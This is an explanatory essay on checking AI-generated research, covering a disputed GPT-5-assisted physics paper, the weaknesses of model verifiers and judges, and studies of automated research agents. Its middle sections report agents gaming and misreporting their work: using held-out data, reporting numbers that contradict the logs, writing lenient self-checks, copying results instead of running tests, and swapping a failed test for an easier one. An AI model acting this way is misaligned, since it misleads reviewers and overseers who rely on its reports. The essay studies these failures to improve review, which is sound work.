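Two quantities that satisfy this equation are said to commute, which means that their order makes no difference. Hsu added a state-dependent term N(x) to the Hamiltonian at each point. If G(x) = H(x) + N(x), the condition becomes:

**[G(x), G(y)] + iħ(D(x, y) − D(y, x)) = 0**

D(x, y) is the change in N(x) when the slice moves forward at y, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. The new part is needed because moving the slice changes the state, and N depends on the state.

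Hsu applied this criterion to three nonlinear theories:

- **Local:** in a theory of Weinberg's type, N(x) depends only on the average value of a field at x. This theory passes if fields at distant points commute, a condition called microcausality.
- **Nonlocal:** N(x) also depends on averages at other points. This theory fails, because moving the slice at y changes an average there and therefore changes N(x).
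- **Delayed:** in a theory by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran, N(x) depends on averages at earlier points from which light could have reached x. Hsu calculated that this theory fails too. According to the notes for his podcast, Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, a referee prompted this test.

Hsu still concluded that the local theory conflicts with relativity. He argued that nonlinear evolution does not preserve microcausality, so fields that commute at first may not commute later.

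### One model to generate and another to verify

To reduce errors, Hsu had one model instance generate each research step and a separate one verify it. He treated agreement between the two as a practical sign that a result was right. He mainly used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* adds that he used DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 in the final rounds.

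Hsu also checked the paper himself and took full responsibility for it. He compares working with these models to working with a "brilliant but unreliable genius", and warns that non-experts who use them in frontier research will probably produce many subtle errors. In the journal paper's acknowledgements, he mentions using AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", so readers had to find his companion article to learn that the main idea came from GPT-5.

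### Oppenheim's comparison of six theories

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was merely unnecessary. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he wrote that physicists had known the answer for 35 years and that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. He updated the post on 7 December 2025 because he had found a more serious problem, which he explained in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

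Hsu had tested only nonlinear theories. Oppenheim compared each of them with a linear theory of the same form, in which the field itself replaces its average value. The results for the nonlinear theories are those Hsu calculated assuming microcausality.

| What the Hamiltonian at a point depends on | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Only that point | Passes | Passes |
| Other points as well | Fails | Fails |
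| Other points, with a delay for light to travel | Fails | Fails |

In every row, the linear and nonlinear versions give the same result. The criterion therefore tests whether the Hamiltonian is local and does not distinguish linear theories from nonlinear ones. The theories that failed in Hsu's paper were both nonlinear and nonlocal, which made it easy to attribute the failure to nonlinearity instead of nonlocality.

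The nonlinear theory in the first row also passes, although physicists had known since 1990 that such theories allow faster-than-light signals. Oppenheim points out that the argument for those signals relies on entanglement and measurement, and Hsu's criterion takes neither into account.

### How a nonlinear theory would allow faster-than-light signals

Nicolas Gisin published the argument in 1990, and Joseph Polchinski reached the same conclusion in 1991. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one particle of an entangled pair. If they measure the particles' spins along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Before any measurement, Bob is equally likely to find his particle's spin pointing up or down, so its average vertical value is 0.

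In Oppenheim's version, the Hamiltonian of Bob's particle is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is the vertical spin, ⟨Z⟩ is its average value and λ is a constant. The particle's spin then rotates about the vertical axis at a speed proportional to ⟨Z⟩. At first ⟨Z⟩ is 0, so the spin doesn't rotate. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the spin of Bob's particle now points down, so its ⟨Z⟩ is −1 and its Hamiltonian is no longer zero. Alice's measurement has instantly changed how a distant particle behaves.

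Bob would not notice this particular change, because a vertical spin stays the same as it rotates about the vertical axis. But Alice can send him a signal if she measures along an axis tilted 45° towards the east:

1. Bob's spin now points either up and to the east or down and to the west, with equal probability.
2. The two possible spins have opposite values of ⟨Z⟩, so they rotate in opposite directions.
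3. After a quarter turn, the sideways part of the spin points north in both cases.
4. If Bob measures along the north–south axis at that moment, he finds north with probability (1 + sin 45°) ÷ 2, or about 85%.

If Alice makes no measurement, Bob finds north 50% of the time. With many pairs, he can tell whether she measured, and if they are far enough apart, he will know before light from her could have reached him. In a linear theory, both possible spins rotate in the same direction, so one ends up pointing partly north and the other partly south, and Bob finds north 50% of the time whatever Alice does.

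The argument relies on the assumption that Alice's measurement immediately changes the state of Bob's particle. Some theorists therefore try to save nonlinear theories by changing how measurement works. In Fedida and Kent's theory, for example, the effects of a measurement spread no faster than light.

### Replies and the paper's present status

In a comment on Oppenheim's post, Hsu asked whether Gisin and Polchinski's argument fails to apply to the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, as he understood Kaplan and Rajendran to believe. If so, he suggested, the theory's failure under his criterion may mean that the criterion is "more powerful than you think". He also noted that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that it is hard to rule out a whole class of theories. Hsu thus defended the criterion as a way to reject one disputed theory, but he did not explain why a test of nonlinearity gives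 the same results for linear theories.

In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri took a more favourable view of GPT-5's contribution. He noted that Hsu had already directed the model towards the state of the whole field, so suggesting the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach was probably not a big step. But he thought it was clever, and apparently new, to work out what foliation independence requires of a nonlinear theory. He agreed with Oppenheim that the criterion detects nonlocality, but thought it could still help to rule out theories whose nonlocality is hidden in their dependence on the state.

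Kajuri also found that GPT-5 had missed an important result. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in more than two dimensions, the change in a quantum field between two arbitrary slices is generally not a unitary transformation, the standard mathematical form for such a change, even for the simplest field. Hsu thanked him for pointing this out and replied that the problem arises when many small steps add up, while his criterion concerns the small steps themselves. Physicists still use the approach; Fedida and Kent, for example, cite the same result and adopt the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation as a simplifying assumption.

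Kajuri suspected that Hsu's argument about microcausality was wrong as well, since it showed only that distant fields might stop commuting. Lajos Diósi, a physicist at the Wigner Research Center in Budapest, confirmed this in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026). In a nonlinear theory, the transformation U that carries the fields forward in time depends on the initial state. But for any given initial state, U is an ordinary unitary operator, so reversing it restores the original fields exactly (UU† = 1, where U† is the reverse of U). If fields A and B commute at the start, the later fields A′ = U†AU and B′ = U†BU also commute:

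**A′B′ − B′A′ = U†(AB − BA)U = 0**

In September 2026 he gave a fuller proof for theories that depend on the state through average values (*Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*). The local theory therefore passes Hsu's criterion, and his reason for rejecting it anyway does not hold.

Oppenheim says that the local theory violates relativity because it allows faster-than-light signals. Diósi says that the equation itself is compatible with relativity, because its results don't depend on the slicing, and that the signals appear only when someone measures entangled particles. But they agree that the criterion does not detect those signals.

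Diósi accepts Hsu's starting point, that a condition of this kind guarantees independence from the slicing, but objects to what Hsu concluded from it. Some reactions went further than the evidence. Peter Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, took Oppenheim to have shown that the paper was "nonsense".

The paper appears in the January 2026 volume of Physics Letters B. Fedida and Kent cited it in November 2026 without mentioning a retraction, and wrote that Oppenheim and Diósi had "rebutted" its analysis. Fedida and Kent's own theory also uses delayed influences, and they calculate that it passes the foliation test. Moving the slice at y cannot change what happened in the past of x, because y is not in that past. The same reasoning should apply to the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, which puts Hsu's third result in doubt too, although Fedida and Kent do not say so. It is still not known whether nature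 is slightly nonlinear.

### Three checks that would have exposed the problem

**A criterion can be tried on theories with known answers.** A test for harmful nonlinearity should pass ordinary local quantum theory and reject Weinberg's theory, which allows faster-than-light signals. Hsu tried a theory of Weinberg's type, and it passed. This was a sign that the criterion measured something else, but he explained the result by adding the argument about microcausality. When a new test gives the wrong answer on a known case, any argument that rescues the test needs at least as much checking as the test. The referee's suggestion could not expose the problem in the same way, because physicists disagreed about whether the Kaplan–Rajendran theory was sound.

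**Changing one property at a time shows which property the criterion measures.** Oppenheim did this. A nonlocal, nonlinear theory that fails the criterion still fails when it is made linear and everything else stays the same, so nonlinearity was not the reason. Kajuri traced the failures to particular parts of the equation. In a linear nonlocal theory, the Hamiltonian's contributions from distant points don't commute. In a nonlinear theory with nonlocal averages, they can commute, but the D terms don't vanish. Both failures come from links between distant points.

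**A reader can check a theoretical argument by finding the older result and working through it.** A literature search would not have been enough here, because Hsu's paper already cites Gisin and Polchinski. Hsu presents their work as support for his view that nonlinearity links distant systems through their shared state. Diósi argues that this misreads Gisin, whose argument needs particles that are already entangled and a measurement on one of them. Someone who had worked through the Alice and Bob example would have seen that the new criterion includes neither the entanglement nor the measurement.

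These checks also work outside physics. If an AI derives a formula for detecting causes in medical records, a researcher could test it on mechanisms A and B from the earlier protein example. The two mechanisms produce identical records, so the formula will give both the same score, even though the protein causes the disease in only one.

### Why correct algebra and agreement did not suffice

The criterion reduces to the standard condition when the extra term N is set to zero, as it should. This is one of the most common checks on a new formula, but here it only shows that the formula is right for linear theories, where the answer was not in doubt. A verifier that checks whether each line follows from the one before could approve the whole derivation without checking whether the result answers the question in the title.

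Adding verifiers helps less if they make the same errors, and King warned that models trained on the same literature may do so. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all miss it for the same reason, the chance remains 30%. Giving every model the same narrow instructions makes shared mistakes more likely.

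Oppenheim's experience supports this. He asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge was "exactly the right one". According to his blog post, Gemini described the paper as a breakthrough but changed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better at first, correctly describing the paper as adding nothing new.

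These were informal trials with models that are now about a year old, so they give no general error rate. But a reviewer that agrees first with the author and then with the critic provides little independent evidence for either. Oppenheim doesn't reject such tools, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his manuscript and simulate a round of peer review. It might be more useful to ask a verifier to look for a theory that passes the criterion but has a known problem, because that search would target the right kind of mistake, though it could fail.

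### What a computer-checked proof can establish

Ordinary mathematical slips are easier to identify. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the release, but this counts only manuscripts withdrawn by the next day. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release*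 (2026).

A proof checker such as Lean can catch a sign error of this kind. Someone writes the definitions, the assumptions and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows. Readers then do not have to trust either the author or a model judge on the logic.

Formal checking in Lean would also have caught one of the faults in Hsu's paper. He argued that nothing guarantees microcausality in a nonlinear theory, but this does not prove that microcausality fails. Trying to fill that gap might have led to Diósi's proof of the opposite.

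But Lean would probably have accepted the criterion itself, stated as a theorem that if a theory's evolution does not depend on the slicing, then the equation holds. Even with a flawless proof, the local nonlinear theory would still satisfy the equation and still allow Alice to signal to Bob.

Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that experts still have to check how someone translated an informal argument into code and whether the result is relevant. A pure mathematics problem is often already stated precisely, so most of this work is comparing the formal version with the original. In physics, someone also has to decide which formal statement captures the physical question. Here, that statement would have had to include an entangled pair and a measurement.

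## Reviewing papers and automated research pipelines

Reviewers usually first see a proposed mechanism in a finished manuscript. They can follow the argument, read the cited papers, recalculate some of the numbers and look for rival explanations. But they may not be able to tell from the manuscript how many analyses an AI system ran before it found one worth reporting, which hypotheses it dropped, or whether it made a prediction before or after it had access to the data.

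The chance of a false positive rises with the number of analyses, from about 23% for five independent tests to about 64% for 20. A manuscript that reports only the successful analysis looks just like one that describes a single planned test.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a project from idea to written paper. The systems had to learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes. The researchers had invented the rule so that the systems could not know it from training. Both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, which researchers should save for the final check, even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied ones, without mentioning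 it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. Even with these, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, although it was looking for known kinds of flaw.

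### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, checked AI-written papers against the code and logs behind them. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting problems come mainly from physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning, and an agent can work on all of them using only a computer. One problem is to find where a theory of energy transfer between crossing laser beams stops agreeing with detailed simulations.

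Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3). Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, no time limit, and a full list of requirements for its own paper. When an agent stopped, the researchers could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work.

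The conditions covered integrity (the reported work took place and the numbers match the logs), completeness (the required files are there) and sufficiency (the result meets the scientist's standard for success). None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 had at least one integrity defect.

| Integrity defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
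| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports results for the baseline method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers had no integrity defects, as did six of GPT-5.6-Sol's and four of Opus 5.5's. Every paper from the other six agents had at least one defect. Opus 5 had no clean papers and its successor, Opus 5.5, had four, which suggests that this problem may shrink quickly.

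The grading was also strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. For instance, 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation. If meeting 90% of the items had been enough, GPT-6-Astra would have met the scientists' standard for success on four problems. The result therefore does not mean that all 135 papers were worthless, but 83 of them also missed a scientific target, which is a more serious failure than a missing file.

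GPT-6-Astra did the grading. The highest-scoring agent was the same model, so it may have favoured its own work. To check its grading, the scientists read papers by three other agents without knowing which agent had written which. GPT-6-Astra agreed with all 41 of their verdicts on whether a paper had achieved its goal, but with only 64% of their criticisms of scientific quality, counting just those that the grading items covered.

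These comparisons are stronger evidence for the finding that no paper succeeded than for the count of 114, because the scientists did not check whether the numbers matched the logs. The judge graded 52 papers four times each and gave 86.5% of them the same integrity verdict every time, so another round of grading could change the count somewhat.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs by hand, drawn from seven of the agents, not including GPT-6-Astra or Opus 5.5. In 58 runs they found lenient self-verification, where an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it.

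Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting for each family. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent used the same program in later reviews, so they did not help.

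In 21 runs, agents narrowed the task without permission. One task was to adapt a quantum simulation method to hardware in which only neighbouring qubits interact. Claude Opus 4.8 had to test its method on two hardware layouts for each of four problems. It skipped the two tests on the first layout that needed the most computation, argued that their results must equal those of an existing circuit, and copied in that circuit's numbers. Its final check covered only the second layout, but it reported a pass for both.

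The argument may well be correct, since the two less demanding runs on the first layout had matched the existing circuit. The agent also recorded the substitution in its log. But someone reading only the results table would assume that each of its eight rows came from its own run. A biology agent could make a similar substitution by arguing that a pathway must behave in neurons as it does in liver cells, then reporting the liver result for neurons.

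Another Opus 4.8 run shows how an agent can explain away a failed test by proposing a new mechanism. The agent used scaled-down simulations of the laser problem to save computing time. It had stated in advance that these should reproduce published results with an error of at most 0.30. Two of the four comparisons failed, the worst with an error of 0.81. The agent then proposed that part of the effect builds up along the beam's path, so a shorter simulation would give a different answer.

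That reason may be right too. But the agent used it to replace the original test with a comparison between the small simulations and its own model's predictions for small simulations, which three of the four passed. The paper disclosed the failure but described the reason for it as "instructive enough to be worth more than the test". It would have been better to test the new explanation, for example by running simulations of several lengths and checking whether the error shrank as predicted.

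### Model judges that accept too much

If agents check their own work too leniently, a separate model judge might help. Its usefulness depends on its recall, the share of true hypotheses it accepts, and its specificity, the share of false hypotheses it rejects.

Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, measured both with 17 hypotheses of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 true and six false. The researchers asked eight models whether the scientific literature supported each hypothesis. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen and Mistral.

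Most of the models accepted all 11 true hypotheses (a recall of 1.0), but GPT-4o accepted only six. Each model rejected between one and three of the six false hypotheses (a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50). A program that always answered "yes" would have been right 11 times out of 17. Seven of the eight models got only one to three more right than that, and GPT-4o did worse, with nine correct answers.

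Six false hypotheses are too few to estimate a model's specificity precisely. If a model rejects three of the six, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%. Each model was also told to imagine that it was "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", which encouraged it to answer "yes". Newer models with neutral instructions may do much better, but a laboratory should measure this before relying on them.

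A low specificity does the most damage when few of the proposals are true. Suppose a system generates 100 mechanisms, five of which are true, and a judge with a recall of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.5 screens them:

**true mechanisms accepted = 5 × 1.0 = 5**

**false mechanisms accepted = 95 × (1 − 0.5) = 47.5**

The judge passes about 52 mechanisms, and under 10% of those are true. The next table repeats the calculation for other specificities.

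| Specificity | False mechanisms accepted | All mechanisms accepted | Share of accepted mechanisms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 84% |

Recall has much less effect on the last column. At a specificity of 0.90, if the judge missed one of the five true mechanisms, 30% of the mechanisms it passed would still be true. A developer who can improve only one of the two rates should usually choose specificity, unless missing a true mechanism would be a serious loss.

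Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias towards "yes" in a much larger sample. For *Unstable Intelligence*, they collected 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. On hypotheses that the original studies had not supported, accuracy rose only from 13.6% to 16.4%.

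Given the 2025 figures, ChatGPT could have reached 80% accuracy overall only if the original studies supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored within about four points of ChatGPT. Cicek and colleagues put the accuracy after adjusting for chance at 60%, but that figure is consistent with a chance baseline of 50%, which makes the task look harder than it was.

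Asking the same question repeatedly would have revealed only some of the errors. In 2025, ChatGPT gave the right answer all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and the wrong answer all ten times for 13.9%. Its answers varied for the other 13.2%, which is about half of the hypotheses it got wrong at least once. As Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, a hypothesis that one study did not support may still be true. GPT-5 mini was a small model, so a stronger judge might do better.

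### How to test a judge

A judge's overall accuracy can hide poor specificity, so it helps to compare the judge with a program that always answers yes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) includes this comparison for a system that decides whether citations are real. The system agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 citations, while always answering "real" would have scored 88%. That difference is four citations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). In a sample with 73 fabricated citations, the system caught 78% of them.

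For measuring how reliably a judge rejects false mechanisms, the number of false cases matters more than the total number of cases. If a judge rejects 45 of 50 known false mechanisms, its specificity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. A laboratory can take false cases from its own failed experiments. It can also create them by reversing cause and effect in established mechanisms, although a judge may find reversals of familiar mechanisms unusually easy to spot.

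Model judges can do well on narrow questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used them for three scoring tasks, including deciding whether a model's formula matched a published one. Five experts labelled samples of the same cases without seeing the judges' decisions. On all three tasks, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

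Open-ended questions are harder to judge. The judges that Bao and colleagues tested found almost every idea acceptable, and those that Zhang and Li tested often rewarded answers that ignored reversed evidence. *HypoKG* (2026) had two model judges score 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. The judges' total scores correlated fairly well (0.776). They agreed most on whether an experiment could test a hypothesis and least on whether its claims were in proportion to the evidence, which is usually the more important question for a proposed mechanism.

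### AI systems as peer reviewers

A reviewer has to do more than a judge, because a useful review identifies what is wrong with a paper as well as whether to accept it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals were correct, important and well supported. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

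GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the problems they raised did not appear in the human reviews. The AI reviewers' mistakes came mostly from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor issues.

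This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can improve a paper, but weaker evidence that it can detect a false mechanism, because journals had accepted all 82 papers and nobody had planted errors in them.

Adding AI reviewers also brings less variety than adding human ones. Two AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. An editor who wants a second opinion on an AI review would therefore do better to ask a person. Human review is still an imperfect standard. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

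### Where a pipeline should stop a false mechanism

A false mechanism may have shaped months of work by the time a manuscript reaches a reviewer. To stop it earlier, a research pipeline should have a condition for rejection at every stage and keep a record that someone else can check.

| Stage | Stop or send back the mechanism if | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No experiment could distinguish it from its rivals | The rivals and what each predicts |
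| Reading | Good evidence contradicts an essential step | The passages for and against each step |
| Analysis | The conclusion does not depend on the data | The data, code and every run |
| Experiment | A prediction about an essential step fails | The prediction, with its date |
| Writing | The text claims more than the records support | The status of each claim |

The system that proposes a mechanism should not also decide whether to accept it. In *HypoKG*, no model scored its own hypotheses, which guards against a model favouring its own work. But a different model may miss the same errors, so the reviewer should rely where possible on something other than a model's opinion, such as a calculation or a measurement. The reviewer should also take its list of requirements from the original plan, because a second agent that reused Fable 5's checking program would also have reported "41/41".

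This separation takes extra time and money. The second model may also be unable to judge some hypotheses. *HypoKG* dropped Claude Sonnet as a judge because its content filter blocked 14% of the hypotheses in an early test. Stricter conditions will also reject some true mechanisms, particularly new ones with little published support. A pipeline can reduce that loss by storing rejected ideas with the reasons for rejecting them, so that someone can revisit them when new evidence appears.

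### Logging hypotheses and beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a way to record how an agent reaches its conclusions. Under its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, a reason for that probability and an observation that could test the hypothesis. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it marks it as dormant and records why.

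The software logs every change in an entry linked to the one before, and nobody can overwrite or delete entries. A reviewer can therefore see ideas that the agent abandoned as well as the one that reached the paper.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about crystals. The agent had to find out which structure a particular simulation model favours for each compound in a family, and why. In one case it assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the arrangement of electrons, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing and judged the explanation refuted. It revised the explanation and gave the new version 0.58, but refuted that too after the probability fell to 0.18. The final paper might have left out both attempts.

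In a comparison on one task, with three runs each, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests. It never explicitly updated a belief, partly because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison therefore shows that the protocol produces a better record, but not that its conclusions are more often true.

The largest gap is that the agent certifies its own evidence. It also chooses the new probability, and the software does not calculate whether the evidence justifies the change. In the three main tasks, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, or may not have tested the hypotheses it rated highly hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, so the threshold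 did little to screen many of them.

The protocol's results also depend on the model. GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis or marked it dormant, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% unresolved. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor, either of which could work directly from the log. The auditor could start with the hypotheses that had the highest initial probabilities.

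A log is of little use if the system leaves out the status of a claim when it writes the paper. Each proposed step should keep a label such as "untested", "supported by association only" or "tested by intervention", and the writing system should not be able to change it. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* similarly advises computational biologists to treat AI suggestions as directions for follow-up, not as evidence. Labels make the prose clumsier, and a paper full of "untested" may look weaker than a rival paper that omits the word. Editors can reduce this disadvantage by asking every author for the same labels.

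### Limiting AI-generated data

Labeling a hypothesis doesn't protect readers if an AI also produced some of the data behind it. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) asks how researchers can use a generative tool without an undetected hallucination leading to a false discovery. Omics, the large-scale measurement of molecules such as genes and proteins, produces datasets so complex that even an expert may not notice a false pattern. Burger describes ten uses he considers manageable.

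| Purpose | Uses | Likely result of an undetected error, according to Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas to test | Screening candidates, adjusting a simulated process, asking "what if" questions | Wasted work or a lost candidate |
| Supplying data for an analysis | Data that show no effect, control samples, altered versions of real data | A real effect goes unnoticed |
| Developing software | Simulation, resampling, enlarging training sets, storing a model in place of data | The ordinary risks of new software |

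The case in the first row is the safest because an experiment still tests the idea before anyone draws a conclusion. If a model wrongly suggests that a protein will bind to a drug, the laboratory test should show that it doesn't.

The second row needs a qualification. Burger argues that if a model generates only the data without an effect, its hallucinations will make those data more varied, so real effects will be harder to detect but false ones won't become more common. This holds only if the hallucinations do add variety. Suppose real measurements without an effect have a standard deviation of 1, so a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold of 1.96. If the generated data have a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold rises to 2.94 and the false positive rate falls to about 0.3%. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the threshold falls to 1.37 and the rate rises to about 17%. Researchers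 should therefore compare the spread of generated controls with that of real ones before using them.

Storing a model in place of the original data also makes review harder. A reviewer who doubts a mechanism may need to reanalyse the actual measurements, because data regenerated from the model could contain the disputed pattern even if the measurements did not.

Burger is more worried about subtle changes to real data than about invented datasets. He told ScienceAlert that an AI tool somewhere in a long analysis might distort or amplify a signal without the investigator noticing (Öz, 2026, *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*). *From descriptive to generative*, a review of methods that map gene activity across a tissue, describes a similar risk when models fill in missing values. It recommends validating the resulting signals independently before treating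 them as discoveries.

Generated data can lower costs and reduce the number of animal experiments, so a reasonable alternative to banning it is for authors to mark every generated or filled-in value and repeat the main analysis without those values. If the evidence for an essential step then disappears, they should treat that step as untested.

### Questions for reviewers

1. **How many analyses did the system run, and how did it choose which to report?** The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested favoured experiments with good results on the test data.
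2. **Do the reported numbers match the logs, and did every planned run take place?** Numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 of the papers that Lee and colleagues examined, and Fable 5's checking program missed four planned experiments.
3. **Did an argument replace a planned test?** Opus 4.8 copied results from an existing circuit instead of completing two expensive runs.
4. **Which predictions failed, and what did the authors do next?** In the laser study, Opus 4.8 explained a failed test away and replaced it with an easier one.
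5. **Who or what accepted the mechanism, and how often does it reject false ones?** The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested rejected at most three of six.
6. **Do the cited papers exist, and do they support the causal claim?** In the same study, Mistral cited 46 papers, none of which was real.
7. **Does the evidence test the causal step or only the effect?** Itraconazole and atenolol worked together against cancer cells, but GPT-4's explanation relied on a process that human cells do not have.
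8. **Would a rival mechanism produce the same results?** Kosmos favoured recycled nucleotides in cooled mice, although its data also fitted slower breakdown.
9. **Does a theoretical test give the right answer on known cases?** The criterion published in Physics Letters B passed a theory that allows faster-than-light signals.
10. **Did a model generate or alter any of the data?** AlphaFold 3 can add detailed structure to parts of a protein that have none.

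## When a proposed idea becomes misinformation

People who propose an untested mechanism usually know it is untested, because they remember which experiments failed and which they never ran. Most later readers see only a sentence or two about it, possibly without the original "may". They can't run the experiment themselves, so they judge the claim by where it appeared and who else repeats it. If one of them cites it as fact, the next reader sees a claim with a reference attached.

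A hypothesis becomes misinformation when someone presents it as established and the evidence doesn't support that. A health website that stated today that CRP causes heart disease would be spreading misinformation, even if its writers meant well.

### Error, carelessness and deception

Intentions still matter for deciding how to respond. People make an honest error when the best evidence they have misleads them, as may have happened to those who expected ziltivekimab to prevent heart attacks. New results correct such errors, and punishing them would discourage useful proposals. A careless assertion is one its author could have checked but didn't. In deliberate deception, the author knows the claim is false.

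A case from 2025 shows that deception of this kind doesn't need AI. The journal Medicine published a report about a man with no symptoms whose heart was in his abdomen. Critics thought the images came from a 2015 satirical paper about the same made-up condition, Tin Man syndrome. Retraction Watch (2025) covered the case on 15 August, and a week later the journal retracted the report and five other papers with shared authors. Nobody had cited any of the six. The author has since admitted that the report was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*.

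These categories fit people better than language models. A company can be careless in building a chatbot, or a user in repeating its answer, but it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot lied about a mechanism.

### An invented disease with an invented cause

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink, and blamed it on blue light from screens. AI systems then repeated both the invented disease and its invented mechanism.

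The team published two blog posts in early 2024, followed by two preprints under invented names. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 26 April. It described a study of millions of images and gave the condition's frequency as about 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 6 May and described a randomised trial in which people sat under a special lamp for up to 12 hours a day for four weeks. Pigmentation supposedly rose by 15% in the exposed group and by less than 2% in the control group.

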